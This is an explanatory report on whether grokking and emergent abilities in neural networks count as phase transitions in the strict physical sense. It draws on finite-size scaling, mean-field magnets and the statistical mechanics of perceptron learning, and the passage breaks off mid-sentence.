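# Are grokking and capability emergence phase transitions in the physical sense?

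## Phase transitions, grokking and emergent abilities defined

In physics, a phase transition is a singular change in a system's large-scale behaviour at a particular value of a quantity that drives it, such as the temperature at which water boils or iron loses its magnetism. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the term for two kinds of sudden improvement in neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure tunes on examples. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early but starts to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. A large language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text) has an emergent ability when it does well at a task on which smaller models score no better than chance.

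Some researchers hold that grokking, capability emergence, or both are phase transitions in the strict sense. Others see slow relaxation towards equilibrium, or just a fast change that doesn't warrant the term. The dispute depends on how physicists define a phase transition.

### Order parameters and infinite size

The control parameter is the quantity an experimenter varies to drive a transition, such as temperature, pressure or, in a learning problem, the amount of training data. The order parameter is a measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other. Examples in Kadanoff's *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) include density for a liquid and its vapour, magnetization (how far the atomic spins point the same way) for a magnet, and the size of the connected cluster for percolation, in which randomly placed links join up across a whole network.

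"Singular" is used here in the mathematical sense, meaning that some bulk property jumps, or bends so abruptly that no smooth function describes it at that point. Bonati, Pelissetto and Vicari (2024), in *Three-dimensional Abelian and non-Abelian gauge Higgs theories*, locate the singularity in the free energy in the thermodynamic limit, where system size goes to infinity with the relevant ratios held fixed. The free energy is the quantity that a system at fixed temperature minimizes, and the system's other bulk properties follow from it.

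A finite system has no singularity. Kadanoff explains that its free energy is, up to a factor, the logarithm of a sum with one term, exp(−energy/T), for every configuration of the system. A magnet of ten spins has 1,024 configurations. Each term is positive and smooth, so the sum and its logarithm are smooth too. This holds for any finite number of spins, and only an infinite sum can produce a singularity. Physicists took a while to accept this. At a memorial meeting for van der Waals in 1937, the audience could not agree on whether such a sum could produce a sharp transition, and the chairman, Kramers, put the question to a vote.

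Strictly, the water in a kettle has no exact boiling temperature, because it contains a finite number of molecules. But that number is about 10^25, so the transition is spread over a range of temperatures far too narrow to measure. In grokking experiments, the "size" may be a number near 100, and the spread matters a great deal.

### A magnet worked out

The mean-field magnet of Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss is about the simplest model with a transition in it. Each spin points up (+1) or down (−1) and feels the average spin m of the others in place of its actual neighbours. A lone spin in a field h, measured relative to temperature, has the average value tanh(h), a smooth S-shaped curve. Put the average m in place of the field, choose units in which the critical temperature is 1, and the magnetization has to satisfy

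m = tanh(m/T).

m = 0 is always a solution. The right-hand side rises with slope 1/T near zero and flattens further out. Above T = 1 it therefore stays below the left-hand side for every positive m, and m = 0 is the only solution. Below T = 1 the right-hand side starts out steeper than the left, and two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative. Both have a lower free energy than m = 0, so the magnet settles into one of them. The magnetization is about 0.17 at T = 0.99, 0.53 at T = 0.9, and 0.96 at T = 0.5.

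For small m, expanding the tanh gives m ≈ √3 (1 − T)^(1/2). Lowering T from 0.99 to 0.9 makes it ten times further from the transition, which multiplies m by roughly three, the square root of ten. The power 1/2 is a critical exponent, the power with which a quantity vanishes or diverges near a continuous transition. Physicists write this one as β. The curve is continuous, but its slope becomes infinite where m reaches zero, which makes that point a singularity.

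Real materials have other values of β. Van der Waals, whose theory of fluids also gives 1/2, knew that one third fitted the measurements better. Critical exponents are still useful evidence because they depend on only a few global features of a system. Bonati and colleagues list these as its dimension, the range of its interactions, the symmetry of its order parameter, and how that symmetry breaks. Systems that share these features have the same exponents, whatever they are made of.

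The equation m = tanh(m/T) is exact only for infinitely many spins. It predicts a transition even in a small magnet, which Kadanoff regards as a grave failure of mean-field theory. The correct behaviour can be calculated for N spins that all act equally on one another. A small magnet keeps flipping between up and down, so m averages to zero at every temperature, and the quantity to follow is the average of its absolute value. At T = 1 that average is about 0.9 N^(−1/4), or nearly 0.3 for a hundred spins, 0.09 for ten thousand and 0.03 for a million. It has a tail above T = 1 instead of departing abruptly from zero. The tail is noticeable over a temperature range that shrinks as N^(−1/2), from around 0.1 for a hundred spins to around 0.001 for a million.

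### Continuous, first-order, or neither

The mean-field magnet has a continuous transition, also called second-order or critical, in which the order parameter changes without a jump but not smoothly. At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps because two distinct states exchange stability.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) explains how smooth laws can produce a jump. In a system of size d, the probability that the order parameter has the value Φ is roughly proportional to exp(−d·S(Φ)), where S is a well-behaved function that does not grow with d. Suppose S has two minima, and the control parameter slowly raises one and lowers the other. When their values differ by 0.01, a system of size 100 is near the higher minimum about 37% as often as it is near the lower one. At size 1,000, the ratio is about 1 in 22,000.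 In a large system, the average of Φ therefore switches from one minimum to the other very close to the point where the two minima are equal.

Nematic liquid crystals, whose rod-like molecules line up along a common axis, are a worked case. In Lammert, Rokhsar and Toner (1995), in *Topology and Nematic Ordering I*, the standard free energy for the degree of alignment S (an order parameter now, and unrelated to the function above) is

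F = (2/3)a(T − T₀)S² − (2/9)bS³ + (4/9)cS⁴.

The cubic term creates a second valley at positive S while the valley at S = 0 still exists. The two are equally deep at T₀ + b²/(24ac), where the alignment jumps from 0 to b/(4c). Just below this temperature the unaligned liquid is metastable, meaning it is locally stable although the aligned state is favoured overall. It can persist until the temperature falls to T₀, the spinodal, where its valley flattens out and disappears. On heating, the aligned state can persist above the transition temperature by one eighth of the distance between T₀ and that temperature. A sample that is cooled and then heated can therefore jump at two different temperatures, an effect called hysteresis.

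The nematic transitions seen in nature are first-order but mostly weak, with the transition temperature close to the spinodal, and light scattering shows fluctuations that look nearly critical. A weak first-order transition is easy to mistake for a continuous one, especially in a small system.

A crossover is a rapid change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. For example, as the field on a collection of non-interacting spins passes from negative to positive, their average goes from down to up along tanh(h). Lowering the temperature can make this change arbitrarily steep, but adding spins does not sharpen it, because a million spins follow the same curve as ten. Crossovers are common in physics. Water can go from liquid to vapour around its critical point without a transition, and Bonati and colleagues note that the electroweak and strong-interaction transitions of the early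 universe were most likely sharp crossovers.

### Finite-size scaling

Since every system that anyone can measure is finite, a single curve cannot separate a transition from a crossover. Physicists compare several sizes instead. Finite-size scaling is the study of how a change sharpens with system size, and it rests on the correlation length ξ, the distance over which parts of a system fluctuate together. Near a continuous transition at the value x_c of the control parameter x, this length diverges as |x − x_c|^(−ν), with ν another critical exponent. In a system of side L it cannot grow past L, and this is where the rounding sets in. What matters is then only the ratio of ξ to L, which leads to the form

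m = L^(−β/ν) F[(x − x_c) L^(1/ν)].

F is the same function for all sizes. If the form holds, plots of m·L^(β/ν) against (x − x_c)·L^(1/ν) coincide for all sizes. On the ordered side, far from x_c, F must grow as its argument to the power β, so that L cancels and the infinite-system law returns. The mean-field magnet obeys the same form with N in place of L, and with the powers 1/4 and 1/2 found above in place of β/ν and 1/ν. Their ratio is β = 1/2.

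Two further quantities are the main ones used to diagnose a phase transition. The first is the susceptibility, which is the response of the order parameter to a small push. In the mean-field magnet above T = 1, a weak field h shifts m by h/(T − 1) in the units used here, so the susceptibility is 10 at T = 1.1 and 100 at T = 1.01. At equilibrium, the susceptibility is proportional to the variance of the order parameter times the system's size, so one can measure it from fluctuations without applying a field.

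The Binder cumulant is a ratio of moments of the order parameter,

U4 = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets stand for an average over many snapshots of the system. It depends on the shape of the distribution of m and not on its width. In the disordered phase of a magnet, m scatters around zero in a bell curve, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ equals 3⟨m²⟩², and U4 is 0. Deep in the ordered phase m is close to one of two opposite values, ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩², and U4 is 2/3. A larger system comes closer to 0 on one side and to 2/3 on the other, so the curves for different sizes have to cross. At a continuous transition they cross at nearly the same point, because at x_c the shape of the distribution no longer depends on L. For the magnet in which all spins act on one another the common value is about 0.27.

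At a first-order transition from a disordered to an ordered state, U4 instead dips below zero. If one snapshot in ten catches the ordered state and m is near zero in the other nine, ⟨m⁴⟩/⟨m²⟩² is 10 and U4 falls to −2.3. *Caution on emergent continuous symmetry* (2016), a simulation study of frustrated magnets, states that the dip narrows with size and, in two dimensions, deepens as L², the number of sites. The dip occurs only if one of the two coexisting states is disordered. When a field flips a magnet from up to down, U4 tends to 2/3 at the transition, as Borgs derives in *The crossover from first to second-order finite size scaling*.

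| As the system grows | Continuous transition | First-order transition | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order parameter | steepens towards a singular curve without a jump | steepens towards a jump | settles on a fixed smooth curve |
| Peak of the susceptibility | grows as L^(γ/ν), with γ a further exponent | grows with the volume | stops growing |
| Binder cumulant | curves for different sizes cross near x_c | develops a deepening dip if one state is disordered | no common crossing |
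| Distribution of the order parameter | no pair of peaks that stays apart while the system is critical | two separate peaks near the transition | a single peak that narrows |

At a first-order transition, the system is in one state or the other, so the variance does not shrink with size. The susceptibility multiplies this variance by the volume, so its peak grows with the volume. *Scaling behaviors at quantum and classical first-order transitions* (2023) adds that the jump is smeared out in any finite system, so one sees the growing peak and the two-humped distribution instead.

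No single entry in the table is conclusive. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) says that a missing crossing could indicate a crossover. A poor choice of order parameter can also hide a crossing. *Frustration without Glass* (2026) combines three pieces of evidence against a crossover: a stable meeting point of the cumulants, a susceptibility peak that grows and narrows, and a common scaling variable. It also cautions that one single-peaked histogram does not establish a continuous transition. Bonati and colleagues add that the scaling form is exact only for large L, and that corrections to it can be sizable for the small systems that are usually practical to study.

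### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the first of the two learning phenomena in networks that fill in the tables of simple operations. The standard test case is modular addition, which means computing (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, the value used in the paper, 50 + 60 gives 13, and there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. The experimenters pick a share of these at random for training, called the training fraction, and keep the rest for validation, the test on unseen examples. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol with no hint of order or size, so it has to learn the structure of the table from the filled-in cells. The paper's network was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

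Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division mod 97. The network answered nearly all training examples correctly in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps. Validation accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They left out weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a network's weights during training, to show how late generalization can begin. With weight decay, networks needed less than half as much data to generalize as with most of the other changes the team tried.

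The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a training fraction of 25 to 30%, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose closer together, with little delay. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalize within the available steps even when trained on 95% of the table.

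Grokking can also occur outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from the arithmetic tasks. Any correct description of grokking therefore has to account for a delay that experimenters can induce or remove.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As models scale up, performance stays near random until a threshold, then rises well above random. They call this change a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in overall behaviour that would not have been foreseen from smaller systems. Their definition involves neither a singularity nor a limit of infinite size.

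Arithmetic is again the usual example. On a set of problems with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose at 13 billion parameters. The accuracy of Google's LaMDA models rose only at 68 billion. Other abilities appeared only at larger scales. On Word in Context, where a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters but not at 62 billion. Wei and colleagues stress that such a threshold is not a fixed property of the ability, since better data may lower it.

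These curves have few points. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes accuracies for three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Accuracy rises most between the last two points, where the number of parameters grows more than thirteenfold. A jump, a continuous singularity and a smooth S-curve would all fit these three points. Researchers also disagree about whether the abruptness comes from how they score the answers.

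The word "emergence" has an older and different meaning in complexity science. For Krakauer and colleagues, a system shows emergence when a new and simpler description of it becomes possible, abruptly or not, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of molecules. They observe that most of the hundred or so papers covered by a recent survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), instead equate emergence with discontinuous appearance. The rest of this report uses "emergent ability" in the 2022 sense.

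### Three horizontal axes

Researchers have reported abrupt changes in learning as training time, the amount of data, or model size increases. These three variables differ a great deal from the point of view of physics.

Training time is not a control parameter in the ordinary sense. Very pure water that is cooled below its freezing point and left undisturbed will freeze quickly at some moment, but that moment differs between samples under the same conditions and does not define the freezing point. Similarly, a steep rise in validation accuracy after 100,000 steps shows only when one run changed. The rise may reflect an underlying transition, as freezing does in the water, or the model may be changing gradually through a region where accuracy responds sharply.

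The amount of training data is a better candidate for a control parameter than training time. An experimenter can fix the training fraction, train until nothing more changes, and compare the final states across fractions. Rubin and colleagues treat grokking this way, as an equilibrium phenomenon driven by sample size, noise or network width, though most descriptions of grokking are about time. In practice, the effects of data and time still get mixed up. Because networks take much longer to generalize as data run short, an experiment that stops after a fixed number of steps will show a threshold in the training fraction even if every network would eventually have generalized.

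Model size poses a different difficulty. Finite-size scaling needs two separate quantities, one to cross the transition and another to enlarge the system while doing so. In the usual plots of emergent abilities, model size is both the quantity that drives the change and the only measure of the system's size. Wei and colleagues point out that most families of language models have scaled training compute roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so curves plotted against either look much the same. They plot no ability against the amount of data because many families used the same number of training examples at every model size.

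### What a claim of a physical transition has to show

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adopt a procedure from condensed-matter physics in which a claim must pass a series of checks. A steep curve at a single size is not enough. The procedure has four requirements that don't depend on the details of their experiment.

1. **A size variable.** There must be something to enlarge while the system stays the same kind of system. For modular addition Bi and colleagues choose p, and argue that a change of width, depth or parameter count swaps one model class for another. Theorists who take the width or the input dimension to infinity choose otherwise, and a transition in one of these limits need not exist in another.

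2. **An order parameter.** It has to separate the two phases. Test accuracy is the obvious candidate, but Bi and colleagues reject it because it registers the network's output and not the reorganization inside. Its fluctuations also need an ensemble. A trained network has no thermal snapshots to average over, so experimenters use a seed ensemble, a set of training runs that differ only in their random choices. The variance across seeds is then a stand-in for the susceptibility, and the equilibrium link between fluctuation and response does not automatically carry over to it.

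3. **A stated control parameter.** The claim must name the quantity that drives the change and the value at which the change happens, with the rest of the set-up held fixed. "During training" does not meet this requirement, and "with scale" meets it only if one says which component of scale varies.

4. **Sharpening with size.** The change must become steeper as the system grows, around a point that settles down, and the susceptibility peak must keep growing. If the peak levels off, the change is a crossover, however sudden it looks at any one size. Here the range of sizes decides how much the result is worth, because a peak that will level off at size 1,000 may still be growing at 300.

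Whether the transition is first-order or continuous is a further question, and it only arises for a claim that has got this far.

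## Sudden learning in the statistical mechanics of the 1990s

Some learning problems meet all four requirements. Physicists solved the simplest of them around 1990 and found that a network's error on new examples can jump to zero at a specific value of α, the number of training examples per weight.

Physicists in the 1990s studied learning in the teacher-student setting. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs. A second network, the student, has to recover the teacher's rule from these labelled examples. In the simplest version both are perceptrons. A perceptron multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. N measures the size of the system, and the theory describes the limit in which N and the number of examples both go to infinity while α, the number of examples divided by N, stays fixed.

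### Counting the weights that fit

In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner proposed setting aside the training procedure and measuring how many weight vectors fit the examples. The Gardner volume is the volume of weight vectors that classify every training example correctly, or their number when the weights are discrete. It resembles the sum over configurations that defines a magnet's free energy, except that each term is 1 for a vector that fits and 0 for one that doesn't.

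If the labels are assigned by coin toss, there is no rule to find, and the volume shows how much a network can memorize. *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025) gives a limit of 0.833 examples per weight for binary weights (each +1 or −1). With continuous weights, the limit is 2. If a teacher supplies the labels instead, at least one weight vector, the teacher's own, always fits, and the question is how close a typical fitting vector is to it.

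The order parameter is the overlap R, the product of the student's weight and the teacher's, averaged over the N positions. It is 1 when the two weight vectors coincide and about 0 when they are unrelated. Each perceptron splits the inputs with a plane perpendicular to its weight vector, and the two disagree only on inputs between their planes. The probability of an error on a new input is therefore the angle between the vectors divided by π, or arccos(R)/π. This is 50% at R = 0 and 14% at R = 0.9.

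The calculation is hard because the examples are random. The volume Z varies by exponentially large factors from one data set to the next, so a few unusual data sets dominate its average. They don't dominate the average of ln Z, so physicists calculate that instead. They use the replica method, which finds the average of Zⁿ for whole numbers n and extends the result to the limit n → 0, where (Zⁿ − 1)/n becomes ln Z. There is no general proof that this extension is valid.

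### The binary perceptron at high temperature

The calculation needs no replicas in the limit of high temperature. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) considers noisy training that ends at a given weight vector with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the number of training examples the vector gets wrong and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. When T is very large, each example has little effect, and the number of examples needed for learning grows in proportion to T. E can then be replaced by its average, αN·arccos(R)/π, which leaves a = α/T as the only parameter.

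A binary vector at overlap R matches the teacher on a share p = (1 + R)/2 of the weights. There are about exp(N·s(R)) such vectors, where

s(R) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

is the entropy per weight. It falls from ln 2 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1, where only the teacher's vector is left. Multiplying the number of vectors by the probability of each gives exp(−N·f(R)), with

f(R) = a·arccos(R)/π − s(R).

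The first term favours vectors that make few errors, and the second favours overlaps that many vectors share. Setting the slope of f to zero gives

R = tanh[a/(π√(1 − R²))].

This looks like the magnet's equation m = tanh(m/T), but here the effective field grows without limit as R approaches 1. Substituting R = tanh u turns the condition into a = πu/cosh u. The right-hand side rises from zero to 2.08 at u = 1.20 and then falls, so the condition has two solutions when a is below 2.08 and none when a is above it. The solution with smaller R is a minimum of f, a state of poor generalization, and the other is the top of a barrier between that state and R = 1.

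| a | Overlap R in the poor state | Error on new inputs | f in the poor state (it is 0 at R = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 39% | −0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 33% | −0.06 |
| 1.7 | 0.58 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 1.9 | 0.67 | 26% | +0.06 |
| 2.082 | 0.83 | 19% | +0.10 |

Perfect generalization becomes the favoured state at a ≈ 1.7, where the equilibrium error drops from 30% to zero. The poorly generalizing state remains metastable up to the spinodal at a ≈ 2.08. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) describes the same behaviour, with hysteresis. The change also sharpens as the network grows, as a first-order transition should. The two states have comparable probability only while N·f is of order one. This condition holds over a range of a about 3/N wide, or 0.003 for a thousand weights.

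R = 1 is a local minimum for every positive a. Changing one weight of the teacher's vector raises the error from zero to 2/(π√N), or about 64 mistakes in 10,000 examples when N = 10,000. The gain in entropy is far too small to offset this increase. Vectors that are almost right are therefore very unlikely, so the student cannot cover the last stretch to the teacher's vector gradually.

In this limit the student's error on its training examples equals its error on new ones, so the student does not memorize the examples before its sudden jump to generalization.

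### Training without noise

At zero temperature, the student is picked at random from the vectors that fit every training example. Its training error is therefore zero at every α, like that of a network that has memorized its data. Györgyi calculated in 1990 that the error on new inputs still jumps to zero, at about 1.25 examples per weight. Lucibello and Malatesta explain the jump by counting the vectors that fit the data. The entropy per weight of these vectors starts at ln 2 with no data and reaches zero at α ≈ 1.245. Below that value, exponentially many vectors fit and a typical one makes errors on new inputs, while above it only the teacher remains. The threshold is not far above the minimum that information theory allows, since N binary weights hold N bits and each label supplies at most one bit.

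The poor state again persists as a metastable state up to α ≈ 1.49. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) identified this state as a spin glass, a disordered arrangement with many competing local optima.

These values came from the replica method, so for a long time they were uncertain. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* gave an early proof of perfect generalization at 2.08 or more examples per weight. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, then bounded the whole learning curve. A vector with error ε fits αN independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). Multiplying this by the number of vectors with that error, exp(N·s), gives the expected number that fit all the examples. Once α exceeds 1.448, this number tends to zero at every error above zero, so any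 procedure that outputs a fitting vector must have found the teacher.

Haussler and colleagues warn that a jump in an upper bound does not prove a jump in the true error, but they note that exhaustive enumeration, for up to 32 weights, agrees with the replica value of 1.245. The full proof came much later, in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), where Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues established the replica formula for a broad class of single-layer models and put the jump at 1.249.

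The standard theory of generalization does not predict any of this. Its bounds, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, hold for every distribution of inputs and fall smoothly, roughly as N divided by the number of examples. For the binary perceptron, they guarantee perfect learning only after on the order of N^(3/2) examples, or about a million for 10,000 weights. The bound of Haussler and colleagues requires 14,480 examples for the same number of weights.

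Their second example can be checked by hand. The student has to learn which of N true-or-false variables must all be true for the answer to be "yes", and the correct rule is that the answer is always "yes". In each random example, about half of the remaining variables are false, and since the answer is still "yes", those variables can be ruled out. With a million variables, about a thousand remain after ten examples, and a rule that requires all of them to be true is wrong on almost every new input. After thirty examples, the expected number left is 0.001. If the number of examples is measured in units of log₂N, the drop in error becomes a jump at 1 as N grows. If the correct answer is always "no", the bound on the error has no jump and falls slowly, roughly as a power law. The network, the inputs and the set of candidate rules are the same in both cases, so whether learning is sudden can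 depend on the correct rule alone.

### Continuous weights

The jump in the perceptron disappears when the weights are continuous. If the weight vector can lie anywhere on a sphere, the entropy at overlap R is ½ ln(1 − R²), which goes to minus infinity as R approaches 1. The high-temperature free energy then has a single minimum, where the error is exactly arctan(π/a)/π. This is 40% at a = 1, 9.7% at a = 10 and 1.0% at a = 100. The error falls smoothly and approaches 1/a at large a. Sompolinsky and colleagues found the same inverse dependence on the number of examples whenever the training error is a smooth function of continuous weights.

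The geometry explains the difference. With continuous weights, each example rules out half of the sphere, and the solutions left after many examples form one convex region, so a student can move between any two of them without leaving it. Binary weights occupy only the corners of a cube, and a path between two corners that fit the examples may have to pass through corners that don't. *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space* connects the two cases by letting each weight take more and more values, which sends the number of examples needed for perfect learning to infinity.

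Noise can remove the jump too. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre studied students smaller than their teacher and showed that this mismatch is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to the data. In the binary perceptron, the error still jumps at low noise, though no longer to the lowest possible value, and the jump disappears at higher noise.

The networks in grokking experiments have hidden units, which can produce a jump in the learning curve even when the weights are continuous, as they are in these networks. On the evidence about continuous weights alone, one would expect smooth curves.

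### Hidden units and specialization

The clearest case is the parity machine, which divides its inputs among K perceptrons and outputs the product of their signs. Kinzel describes a student and teacher that are both parity machines with continuous weights. Up to a critical α, the student fits all of its examples, a number of order N, but is still right on exactly half of new inputs. At the critical α the error suddenly drops, and after that it declines as 1/α.

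To see how this can happen with K = 3, suppose each of the student's three perceptrons has a small overlap R with its counterpart. Each then agrees with its counterpart more often than chance by an amount proportional to R, but the product of the three agrees with the product of their counterparts more often than chance only by an amount proportional to R³. The overlap also lowers the entropy by an amount proportional to R². For small R, the loss of entropy outweighs the gain in agreement, so a small overlap raises the free energy. In the high-temperature limit, the state with R = 0 is therefore stable against small changes however much data there is. Only a large overlap, reached in one jump, can lower the free energy. Of all the models from this period, this one is the closest to grokking, since it combines a perfect fit with chance-level generalization, though it does so at equilibrium,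 without any delay.

In a committee machine, the hidden perceptrons take a majority vote. Kinzel reports a 1992 calculation by Schwarze and colleagues in which a committee of three perceptrons with binary weights learns from a single perceptron, the teacher, at high temperature. With few examples, all three members have the same partial overlap with the teacher. As the number of examples increases, one member suddenly matches the teacher exactly and the error drops. At a second jump, another member does the same. Two votes out of three decide the outcome, so the third member's overlap falls to zero, where the entropy is largest.

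Physicists call this specialization, meaning that previously interchangeable hidden units take on different roles. It also occurs when the teacher has several hidden units and each student unit aligns with a different one. *The committee machine* (2018) analyses this transition in two-layer networks and finds no specialization in linear ones.

Some transitions that occur as the amount of data increases are continuous. In Kinzel's example, unlabeled points lie in two overlapping clouds in N dimensions, and the task is to find the direction that separates the clouds. Below a critical number of points per dimension, the direction of greatest variance has no overlap with the true direction. Above it, the overlap grows from zero, much as magnetization does in a ferromagnet. In simulations with N = 1,000, the onset is visibly rounded rather than sharp, as finite-size theory predicts.

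### A favoured solution that no efficient algorithm finds

The calculations so far show which state is favoured, but not whether an algorithm can reach it. In their 2017 paper, Barbier and colleagues compare these calculations with approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight. For large N, its overlap with the teacher follows an exact equation whose fixed points are the stationary points of the same free-energy function that determines equilibrium. The algorithm starts with almost no overlap, improves until it reaches the poor state, and stops there. It reaches the teacher only once the poor state no longer exists.

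For the binary perceptron this happens at α ≈ 1.493, the zero-temperature spinodal. Physicists located that value around 1990 without giving it any algorithmic meaning. Barbier and colleagues call the range from 1.249 to 1.493 the hard phase, where the examples determine the rule but no known efficient algorithm finds it. They tend to conjecture that none exists, but the question is open. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that solve the problem, at least when α is outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5.

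The gap can be larger for other rules. In one such rule, a perceptron's output depends only on whether the absolute value of its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. When the threshold makes both outputs equally common, one example per binary weight is enough in principle, the minimum that information theory allows, but message passing needs 1.566. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this rule. It learned the rule only approximately, and needed far more examples and training steps than message passing to do so.

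Continuous weights remove this gap in the perceptron as well. Barbier and colleagues solved a version in which some weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian. In that version, the error declines smoothly, message passing is optimal at every α, and plain logistic regression comes close to optimal.

An experiment that varies the amount of data therefore measures the threshold of its training procedure. That threshold may be the spinodal or some other point, and it need not be where the two states are equally favoured. The same applies to the training fraction at which a network starts to grok.

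### Specialization in wide networks

The models of the 1990s had one layer or a handful of hidden units. Physicists have only recently been able to treat hidden layers whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and these also show transitions. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) distinguishes two phases. When data are scarce, the student can recover only certain sums over the teacher's hidden units, and none of its units lines up with any of the teacher's. With enough data, it enters a specialization phase, in which its units line up with the teacher's. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, extended this to general activation functions and weight distributions and found several transitions as the data increase.

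Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, followed the hidden units one at a time. In their teacher, unit i responds to one direction in the input, which they call a feature, and contributes to the output with strength v_i. Some contribute much more than others. For n examples in d dimensions, they find that the best possible student can recover feature i only if

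(n/d)·v_i²/(Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. Δ is the variance of the noise in the labels, and ε is the student's current error, which acts as additional noise. As n grows, the features cross the threshold in order of strength, and at each crossing the overlap with that feature jumps from zero to a finite value.

The jumps can add up to a smooth curve. If the strengths fall off as 1/i, the number of recoverable features grows as the square root of n, so four times the data doubles it. The error falls as n^(−1/2) until every feature is above threshold, after which it falls as 1/n. A plot of total error against data would show these two power laws, with the transitions visible only as small steps or not at all. With two wide hidden layers, the calculation gives no learning below a certain amount of data, at which the first layer and the strongest features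 of the second appear in one jump.

The evidence for this is good but not complete. The derivation is heuristic and covers activation functions that satisfy a symmetry condition, as all odd functions such as tanh do. Simulations with 100 hidden units and 200 inputs agree closely with the predicted curves. But Nguyen and Barbier started these simulations with the recoverable features already set to the teacher's values, so they test whether the specialized state is stable, not whether a student reaches it from a random start. They also trained students with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. When the width was close to the number of recoverable features, the error followed the predicted powers of n. A small gap remained at the weakest features, and Nguyen and Barbier leave open whether it reflects a hard phase or their training procedure.

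### From amount of data to training time

These models settle one point in the dispute over grokking by showing that a learning system can have a phase transition in the strict sense. They also show that a system can fit its training data perfectly without learning anything about the rule.

These results do not include grokking itself, because every curve in this section gives the state that a student reaches at equilibrium, or the best prediction possible, for a fixed amount of data. The curves leave out time, so they cannot show a delay. Kinzel does describe long plateaus followed by a sudden drop when a network sees a new example at each step, but these come from slow motion near a fixed point and do not require a phase transition.

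Metastability may link these transitions to grokking. In the binary perceptron at a = 1.9, the poor state is metastable, and a barrier of 0.018 per weight separates it from the rule. Noisy training has to cross this barrier by chance, and the typical waiting time grows with the number of weights N as exp(0.018·N), a factor of about 6 for a hundred weights and about 60 million for a thousand. A student would fit the data as well as the poor state allows, stay there for a long time and then switch to the rule. If grokking works like this, then between the transition and the spinodal the delay should grow exponentially with system size and vary widely between runs.

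The networks in grokking experiments may not have such a barrier. They are trained by gradient descent, often with little noise, and do not sample weight vectors with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Their inputs also differ. A perceptron student is trained on an unlimited supply of random vectors, whereas the table for addition mod p has only p² entries, which follow a strict pattern. It is not obvious which ratio should stay fixed as p grows. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's theory of grokking as a first-order transition has to account for these differences in networks with continuous weights.

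## The case that grokking is a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derive a jump in a network with continuous weights by analysing its hidden neurons one at a time. In their theory, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, a neuron's weights at equilibrium cluster around values unrelated to the rule while data are scarce. At a critical amount of data, a second cluster that matches the rule becomes equally favourable, and neurons start to switch to it. They propose that this switch underlies grokking.

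### Noisy training as sampling

Their main example is a teacher-student problem. Each input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The teacher projects x onto a fixed direction w* of length 1, which gives a single number z = w*·x, and returns

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z).

The expression in brackets is uncorrelated with z, so a student can learn the linear part of the rule without learning any of the cubic part. The student has one hidden layer of N neurons (N now counts neurons, not weights). Neuron i computes erf(w_i·x), an S-shaped function of its projection of the input, and the network outputs a weighted sum of these values. Training adjusts both layers.

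Rubin and colleagues train the student by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and a dose of random noise at every step. Like the noisy training of the perceptron, this process ends up visiting each possible set of weights with a fixed probability, here proportional to

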